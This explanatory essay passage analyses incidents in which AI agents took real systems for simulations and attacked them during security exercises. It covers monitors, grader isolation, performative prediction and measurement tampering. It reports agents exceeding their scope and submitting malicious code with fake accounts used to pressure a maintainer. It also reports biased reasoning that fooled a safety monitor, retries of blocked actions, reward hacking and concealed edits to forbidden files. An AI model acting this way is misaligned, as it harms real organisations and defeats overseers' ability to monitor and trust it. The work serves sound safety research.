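To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the run. The fresh copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model's written reasoning described new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions, treated it as part of the simulation in 72%, and didn't address the matter in 27%. Some of the difference arises because the fresh copies had to answer a direct question. But when the model took a position during the run, it still treated the evidence as simulated about 98% of the time.

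The fresh copies also hadn't seen the statement that there was no internet access, and that statement was a good reason to expect a simulation. Suppose it made a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each output was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The model took nearly 1,900 actions, and ten such outputs would be enough to make the odds about even, since 2^10 is 1,024.

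This calculation assumes that the outputs are independent evidence, which they may not be. A perfect copy of the internet would produce the same outputs as the real one, so no output could count against the hypothesis that the agent is using a copy. Mythos 5 moved towards this hypothesis when it took real websites as signs of a "very elaborate" simulation. An agent that adopts such a hypothesis can't test it by looking at more websites, so it has to consider how plausible it is that someone built a copy of the internet for one exercise, and how much harm the agent would do if the internet were real.

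Anthropic also stopped the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after deciding to publish the software, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. This share fell to about 15% over about the next 200 actions and was close to zero when the model published the software, although nothing in the evidence justified the fall. The share rose again, to between 30% and 40%, after the system replaced the long history with a summary for the second time, which suggests that the history had been influencing the model's answers. However, the share had fallen after the first summary.

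### Changing the belief without changing the action

Anthropic next edited the evidence at certain points in the run and let the model continue from there. When Anthropic added signs that the situation was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays from this point, whether the added evidence pointed to reality or to a simulation. In replays from an earlier point, when it was only investigating its surroundings, it acted outside the exercise 74% to 89% of the time, depending on the condition.

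The 88% is how often the model mentioned that the target might be real, not how probable it thought this was. Anthropic also asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. Across both points, it said they might in 10% of the unedited replays and 17% of those with added signs of reality, a difference that could be due to chance. The model may therefore have believed it was about to do harm and ignored that belief, or it may hardly have believed it.

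In replays where Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued with its original way of publishing the software. In 22% of them, though, it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

Reminders about the limits of the exercise became less effective as the model took more turns after reading them. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when it read this message just before acting, in 55% when it had taken one turn since, in 45% after two turns and in 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found it in the two other incidents it studied in depth.

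Ortega and colleagues' theory is one possible explanation. A model that has written "this is a simulation" and acted accordingly may treat its own words and actions as evidence that someone had checked the claim. But Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 on the results of its own actions as well as to imitate experts, and training on results should reduce such delusions. Training that rewards completed tasks could produce the same momentum by making the model less likely to give up. The replays don't show which explanation is right.

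Anthropic also looked for doubts that the model didn't express, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the translation contained a signal that the environment was real. Such translations can include things that aren't in the internal activity, and Anthropic considers this evidence weak.

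### Three models with different mistakes

Anthropic studied two other models in similar depth. One, an internal research model, lost access to its intended target when the exercise shut the machine down after 24 hours. It then spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed copy of the internet. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be real, while the original had called 31% real, 38% simulated and 24% ambiguous. When Anthropic replayed these tests, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

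The other was Claude Opus 4.7, which came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When asked during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the company's system.

| Model | What it believed | Effect of evidence that the target was real | What stopped it |
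|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | More mentions of doubt, but no clear change in its actions | A plain statement that the host was real (for the original route), or usually a reminder of scope just before it acted |
| Internal research model | The internet was a sealed copy | It backed off in 5.5% of replays with a real company's name, and in none with a fictitious name | A statement placed in its own reasoning that the target was real |
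| Opus 4.7 | The company was real and had agreed to take part | It accessed the company's site in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the added evidence | A note from the operator that access was prohibited |

Opus 4.7 already believed the company was real, so more evidence of this didn't affect it. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted did, reducing the share of replays in which the model accessed the site to about 23%, and most of those involved only reading. On its own, the model questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays.

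The internal research model did stop its attack in the original run, after it recognised a real company's name. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. But if the same reasoning led it to continue each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

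The three models faced different situations, so the table isn't a ranking. Anthropic also replayed the same decision points with other models. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, always declined to continue at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but almost never declined at the point where the internal research model had begun to attack neighbouring systems.

### A false belief or biased reasoning

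In its July account, Anthropic attributed these incidents to a false belief. The models had been told they were offline, so they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic considered this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It was also encouraged that the internal research model, the most recent of the three, had stopped by itself.

In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It still found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they did.

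The September explanation fits the evidence on Mythos 5 better. A model that was simply misinformed should become less sure that its environment is simulated as evidence accumulates that it is real, but Mythos 5 became surer. Anthropic also asked it why it was continuing in cases where it had admitted some chance of real harm. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

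In one such exchange, the model first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered this to between 1% and 2%. Suppose that harming a real organisation is 100 times as bad as failing an exercise. Continuing is then worthwhile only if the chance that the target is real is below about 1%. Better evidence would have raised the model's estimate, but both estimates were already high enough that it should have stopped, and it didn't.

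The July explanation is partly right. Plain statements stopped the models, which wouldn't happen if their beliefs had no effect on their actions. A sentence in the internal research model's reasoning saying that the target was real stopped the attack in every replay, compared with 14% of replays for a neutral sentence. Evidence can help such a model if something makes it accept the evidence. However, when Anthropic replayed its tests with only unambiguous signs of reality, the model left the real systems alone but always began to look for other targets that might be simulated.

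An agent can exceed its intended scope even without a false statement about internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, deliberately gave models internet access in its security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, although AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the researchers weren't yet sure to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

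Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the test in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though these were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

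Training may have encouraged Mythos 5 to believe that it was in a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, so that conclusion is usually right during training, and the training data had poor coverage of situations in which it was false. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model used the conclusion to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive actions. But this behaviour became less common as training went on, and Anthropic did not identify a single cause.

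### Separate readers of the evidence

Since the fresh copies interpreted the evidence better than the model that was pursuing the task, an operator could have a separate model read each output without the agent's explanation. Suppose this model calls 79% of outputs from the real internet real and, in tests, also calls 40% of outputs from a good simulation real. If it calls eight of ten outputs real, the evidence favours the real internet by about 28 to 1, if its mistakes are independent. A model that shares the agent's weights may make the same mistake repeatedly, so the evidence could be much weaker.

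Whoever reads an agent's records also has to be independent of the agent's reasoning. Anthropic tested a monitor, a language model that looks for dangerous behaviour in records of completed runs. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning convinced the monitor that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

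For the internal research model, removing the reasoning had the opposite effect. The monitor flagged this run only because the model eventually recognised the harm and wrote about it. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing, perhaps because it wasn't clear from the actions alone that the systems were real. An operator should therefore run the monitor both with and without the agent's reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm.

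### Tests and limits that apply before the agent acts

Testing whether a target is real does little good if the agent can reinterpret the result. The internal research model ran many tests, but it accepted weak signs of a simulation and explained away strong signs of reality. An operator could require the agent to write down beforehand which results would count as evidence of a real system, and have a separate program compare the results with that list. Mythos 5 never tested its environment systematically after reaching the internet. For an agent like this, the operator also has to require the test before any action that could harm someone.

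If the simulation could be a perfect copy of the real environment, no test that the agent runs from inside can show which of the two it is in. But the operator knows which machines belong to the exercise, so the software that connects the agent to its tools could check every address against a list of these machines and refuse the rest. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Such a barrier works even when the agent's actions don't depend on its beliefs.

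A separate program can also judge each action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic estimates that the program in its coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions, which looked more like a normal exercise. In replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying a similar action.

Agents also need a way to give up. When Anthropic offered the internal research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model used it in every replay within four turns of losing its target. In replays from the point where the model was considering whether the internet was real, it used the command within ten turns only 40% of the time. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to end its task eight times, but the command didn't work, and the model then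 attacked outside systems.

### Self-correction with and without outside feedback

Developers often ask a model to review its own answer for mistakes. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that the language models of the time usually failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems this way and sometimes made them worse. The models did better when the researchers used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising.

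A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right. When it reviews them, it corrects 30% of the wrong ones but also spoils 10% of the right ones. Its accuracy falls to

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

If an outside check, such as a program's test results, identifies the wrong answers, the agent revises only those. If it corrects 30% of them, its accuracy rises from 80% to 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 86%, although it is no better at correcting mistakes than it was without the check.

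The Claude incidents show how much a model's review of itself can depend on the question. Opus 4.7 at first said in 75% of its answers that it had permission. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it didn't. The internal research model always admitted some bias when asked about it, but changed its conclusion to say that the environment was real in only 28% of its answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the question was described as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. None of these questions gave the models a new measurement, and a leading question may produce agreement without a change of belief. Asking GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs in finished code had a similar limit.

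Developers can also use outside feedback in training to correct the habits behind a mistake. Anthropic built training tasks that were impossible to complete honestly and rewarded the model only for accepting this. It left these tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. In a later experiment, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further with more of these tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, fell from 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5.

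Newer models reason better about such situations, but the problem remains. In 150 simulated exercises per model, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right in these tests, so the results don't show how often they would reach the same conclusion on the real internet and act on it.

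## When the agent or its prediction changes the measurement

Even an agent that interprets its evidence fairly can reach wrong conclusions if its own predictions or actions produced that evidence. Comparing a prediction with an outcome is a sound test only if the prediction doesn't change the outcome and the agent can't alter the measurement.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates a high risk of default for a loan applicant. The bank therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

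Suppose a rating agency publishes the probability *p* that a supplier will fail within a year. Customers who see a high number take their orders elsewhere, so the true probability becomes

0.1 + 0.8p

Ten percent of such suppliers would fail if the agency published a forecast of 0%. Suppose it publishes 10% instead. Then 18% fail, so the agency refits its model and publishes 18%. The next year 24% fail, and the year after that 30%. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 50%, where the forecast stops changing. The forecast is then perfectly calibrated because half of the suppliers fail, but four out of five of these failures would not have happened if the agency had published 0%.

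Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes when the model with parameters θ is in use, and ℓ for the loss. A model is performatively stable if no other model fits the outcomes it produces any better:

θ_stable = argmin over θ of E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ_stable)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the outcomes that it produces itself:

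θ_optimal = argmin over θ of E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

The forecast of 50% is stable. It resembles a self-confirming model, because the data it produces keep agreeing with it, but it isn't false.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and outcomes don't react too strongly to the model's predictions. For squared error in the supplier example, raising the forecast by one point must change the true probability by less than one point, and it changes it by 0.8 points. With stronger reactions, retraining may never settle. For example, if all drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a traffic jam is at least 50%, and otherwise all use it and cause a jam, the retrained forecast keeps alternating between 0% and 100%.

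The stable forecast does not necessarily score best. The table gives the expected Brier score (lower is better) in the supplier example.

| Published forecast | True failure rate | Part due to the forecaster's error | Part due to randomness | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.006 | 0.148 | 0.154 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.006 | 0.148 | 0.154 |
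| 100% | 90% | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

The expected score, 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p), is highest, and therefore worst, at 50%, which is the only accurate forecast. A forecaster can score better by pushing the true rate towards 0% or 100%, where the outcome is less random. Publishing 100%, which ruins nine suppliers in ten, gets the same score as publishing 0%. The logarithmic score has a similar fault. Its best forecasts are about 4% and 96%, which lead to true rates of about 13% and 87%.

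The forecast a system learns depends on how its developers train it. Refitting to past outcomes treats those outcomes as fixed and leads to a forecast of 50%. Reinforcement learning that rewards a forecast's score after publication also rewards the effect of publishing it on the outcome, so it leads to an extreme forecast.

At 50%, the agency cannot see a problem in its records, because forecasts and outcomes agree. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervention tests to detect such effects. In a simple test of this kind, the agency would withhold its forecasts for a random half of the suppliers. If customers treat an unrated supplier like one rated 0%, about 10% of the unrated suppliers would fail, compared with 50% of the others. About 20 suppliers in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

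The sample also has to react to predictions as the wider population would. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers an app whose predictions affect both its existing and potential users. In the worst case, existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite.

### Scoring rules when predictions have effects

Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast honest if it equals what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public. They proved that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases in which the only honest forecast doesn't have the best expected score. Under fairly mild conditions, a best-scoring forecast that gives every outcome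 a nonzero probability is almost never honest.

The error is small when the forecaster has little influence on the outcome. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. An honest forecast, one that matches the chance it produces, is 72.2%. But forecasting 75% gets the best expected Brier score, and the true chance is then 72.5%, so the error is 2.5 percentage points. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues showed that the error under the Brier score is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. In this example the maximum is 0.1 × 25, or 2.5 points, which equals the actual error.

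If an event has two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as desired. The drawback is that the stakes vary enormously. A human forecaster might have to earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every such rule has this drawback, and that no such rule exists for three or more outcomes.

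Training that holds the outcome fixed while it improves the forecast does lead to honest forecasts, but an event can have several of them. In their example of a bank run, a newspaper's forecast *p* makes the true probability

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

so 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest. Refitting from a forecast of 50% leads down to 10%, while refitting from 70% leads up to 90%. A forecaster trained to get the best possible Brier score would publish 100%, which would make a run about 95% likely.

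#### Forecasts that depend on the response

Forecasting what will happen under each possible response removes part of the problem. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses the example of an epidemic. Suppose there will be many infections without social distancing and few with it, and officials impose distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%. No single probability of many infections can then be right, but a forecast that gives the outcome both with and without distancing is right whatever the officials do. This works if the forecast affects infections only through the decision on distancing.

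Ordinary scoring rules can still reward a false conditional forecast. Suppose one project succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%, and a manager picks the project with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.25, because the manager picks the first project. If the forecaster claims that the first project has only a 20% chance, the manager picks the second, so the false forecast is never tested and the expected score improves to 0.19.

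Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the forecaster's error and leaving out the part due to randomness. If *n* cases with the same response had a forecast of *f* and a success rate of p̂, their estimate of the squared error is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂) / (n − 1)

The second term corrects for chance variation in the success rate. With this score, the forecaster gains nothing by steering the manager towards the more predictable project. But it can lie about a project that the manager never picks without lowering its score, so the manager has to pick each project some of the time. In the supplier example, this score favours the forecast of 50%, which is honest but still causes most of the failures.

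### Scoring only predictions nobody has read

Another remedy is to score a forecast only when no one could have acted on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. Usually the system shuts the oracle down without a reward, and people then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, it hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic program then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule. The oracle can earn a reward only in an erasure, so its best answer to a question about a quantity *F* is

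E(F | erasure)

This is the expected value of *F* when no one reads the answer. The oracle gains nothing from a self-fulfilling forecast.

For the suppliers, the oracle would answer 10%, again assuming that customers treat a missing forecast like a forecast of 0%. But once people read this answer, 18% of the suppliers fail. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same kind of gap in an experiment with 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was published, a company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would have been and 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. A small neural network learned to predict the profits in erasures almost perfectly, but its predictions remained wrong for profits after publication. For a warning, a forecast of what would happen without publication may be the useful one, since people want to know what will happen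 if they do nothing.

Collecting training examples through erasures also takes many questions, about 100,000 for 1,000 examples if the system hides one answer in a hundred. After an erasure, the user can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then predict a world in which someone reads the second one's answer. The program also has to be able to check the outcome. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, for example, someone has to test the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden.

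*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which erasures happen only in the model that the system uses for planning. No real answers have to be erased, but the answers depend on how well that model represents a world in which nobody reads them. The original design doesn't need such a model, but it needs a scoring program that the oracle can't manipulate.

### Agents that can alter the reading

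Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a device called a delusion box, which sits between the world and an agent's sensors. The agent can program the box to replace any observation with another. They considered four idealised agents, three of which would use it:

- An agent that seeks reward makes the box report the highest reward at every step.
- An agent that seeks a goal makes the box show that it has reached the goal.
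- An agent that seeks correct predictions makes the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict.

The last of these agents would have almost no prediction error and would learn nothing more about the world. The fourth agent seeks observations that rule out as many possible worlds as it can. It has no lasting use for the box, because the box can only show what the agent has programmed it to show.

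Ring and Orseau give informal arguments about agents with unlimited computing power, so their work doesn't show how often real agents would behave this way. The agent that seeks knowledge isn't a general solution, because it has no other goal and so would have no reason to avoid an informative experiment that wrecked a building.

An agent can also find a faulty reading by accident. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest reading. They write the observed reward in state *s* as

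r̂(s) = C_s( r(s) )

where *r* is the true reward and C_s is the distortion in that state. In the shower, C_s turns every true reward into 1.

They proved that no agent can reliably do well if every distortion is possible. Each world has a mirror image in which the good states are bad and sensor errors leave all the readings unchanged. The agent behaves the same in both worlds, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. The robot can't rule out that the shower really is good and its readings for baking cakes are wrong.

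In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. The robot therefore judges the shower only by the sensor that the shower has broken. Everitt and colleagues suggest letting the agent learn about each state from other states as well, for example through a supervisor's later evaluation. If at most *q* states distort what the agent observes, it can learn a state's true reward by observing that state from one state known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* states. With *q* = 2, five states are enough, because at least three give the true value.

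### When agreement between sensors is weak evidence

The majority reading from a group of sensors is reliable only if few of them can fail together. Suppose three sensors always detect a closed door, but each has a 10% chance of reporting an open door as closed. If their errors are independent, three reports of "closed" favour a closed door by 1,000 to 1. Now suppose that in 2% of cases with an open door, a shared fault makes every sensor report "closed". The same three reports then favour a closed door by only about 48 to 1. Adding a hundred more sensors subject to the same fault could not raise this above 50 to 1. A fourth sensor that the fault can't affect, such as a camera on a separate power supply, would help much more.

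An agent that benefits from a particular reading has a reason to change every sensor it can reach, so the agent can be the shared fault. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four sets of test cases in which all the measurements sometimes agree and are all wrong. In one set, short programs start with a diamond in a vault, and three measurements check the contents' shine, their hardness and whether a printed description mentions a diamond. One program removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock and rewrites the functions behind the other two measurements, so all three indicate that the diamond is still there. In the harder part of the training data, a fifth of such unanimous results were false.

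A detector could learn from simple cases in which tampering was impossible and from harder cases without labels giving the true outcome. One method learned to recognise cases in which the measurements disagreed, which can be a sign of failed tampering, and then looked for similar signs in cases where they agreed. It beat simple methods on the diamond cases. It also did best on stories about an AI that might fake its profits, but was still far from perfect there. None of the methods helped much to distinguish correct programs from faulty ones that passed all their tests. Roger and colleagues constructed the tampering themselves, so a real agent might leave different traces. Their results still give operators a reason to keep each sensor's readings separately, since an average would hide any disagreement.

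### Readings the agent cannot write to

Tests of language-model agents show that restricting access to the grader can prevent much of this behaviour. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks that they could complete honestly or by a shortcut. The share of runs in which a model took a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them. When it could not reach the file, it solved the task honestly. Restrictions of this kind reduced the share of runs with shortcuts by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 88%, without lowering the success rate.

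The grader also needs to measure the results itself. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions and found that the program never loaded the model the agent was supposed to train. The agent submitted invented results and an empty model file, and the program accepted them. A second grader, outside the agent's workspace, exposed the shortcut by recomputing the results on hidden data.

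Newer agents still try to interfere with graders, but isolating the grader well can keep these attempts from working. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) contained an attempt to gain points without doing the intended work. One model tried to hide changes to files it wasn't allowed to touch by editing the program that collected its changes. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the verifier used its own clean copy of the source and its own checking code. Isolation doesn't broaden a narrow test, so the verifier also needed hidden checks, which caught a model that had hard-coded fast routes for the functions it could see.

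Isolation is harder when an agent's job includes changing its own software. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) studied agents that rewrite the programs that run them, score each new version and decide which to keep. In one example, two lines of code hidden among useful edits replace the measured accuracy with 100% before the program saves it. The researchers used GPT 5.6 Luna to audit published runs of five such systems, and it flagged tampering in 18% to 85% of iterations, depending on the system.

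These percentages are hard to interpret. The definition of tampering covers missing and wrongly attributed records as well as false scores, and it doesn't require that the edit helped the agent. The auditor also makes mistakes. In a test with planted edits, it found 75% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If an iteration contained only ten harmless edits and the errors were independent, the auditor would wrongly report tampering 48% of the time.

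An agent that can't edit a record can still manipulate what the record measures. For example, a heating controller that can't edit the thermometer's readings can still heat only the corner where the thermometer hangs. A second thermometer across the room would reveal this, as would a person who occasionally measured the temperature somewhere else.

Auditing an agent's results later requires a measurement that doesn't pass through the agent. To check a warehouse agent's stock records, for example, an auditor has to count the boxes, because rereading the agent's ledger would only repeat any false entry. The agent also shouldn't be able to predict which results the auditor will check. If the auditor checks a random 5% of results and the agent falsifies 40 of them, the chance of missing all 40 is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. If the agent falsifies only one, the chance of missing it is 95%.

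Finding no errors in a sample also leaves some doubt about the rest. Thaman checked 50 runs in which an automatic classifier had found no shortcut, and found none either. That result would be fairly likely even if the classifier had missed shortcuts in a few percent of such runs, and would be unlikely only if the rate were above about 6%. A random audit can therefore estimate how often readings are false, but if a dangerous action depends on a single reading, that reading needs an independent check before the agent acts.
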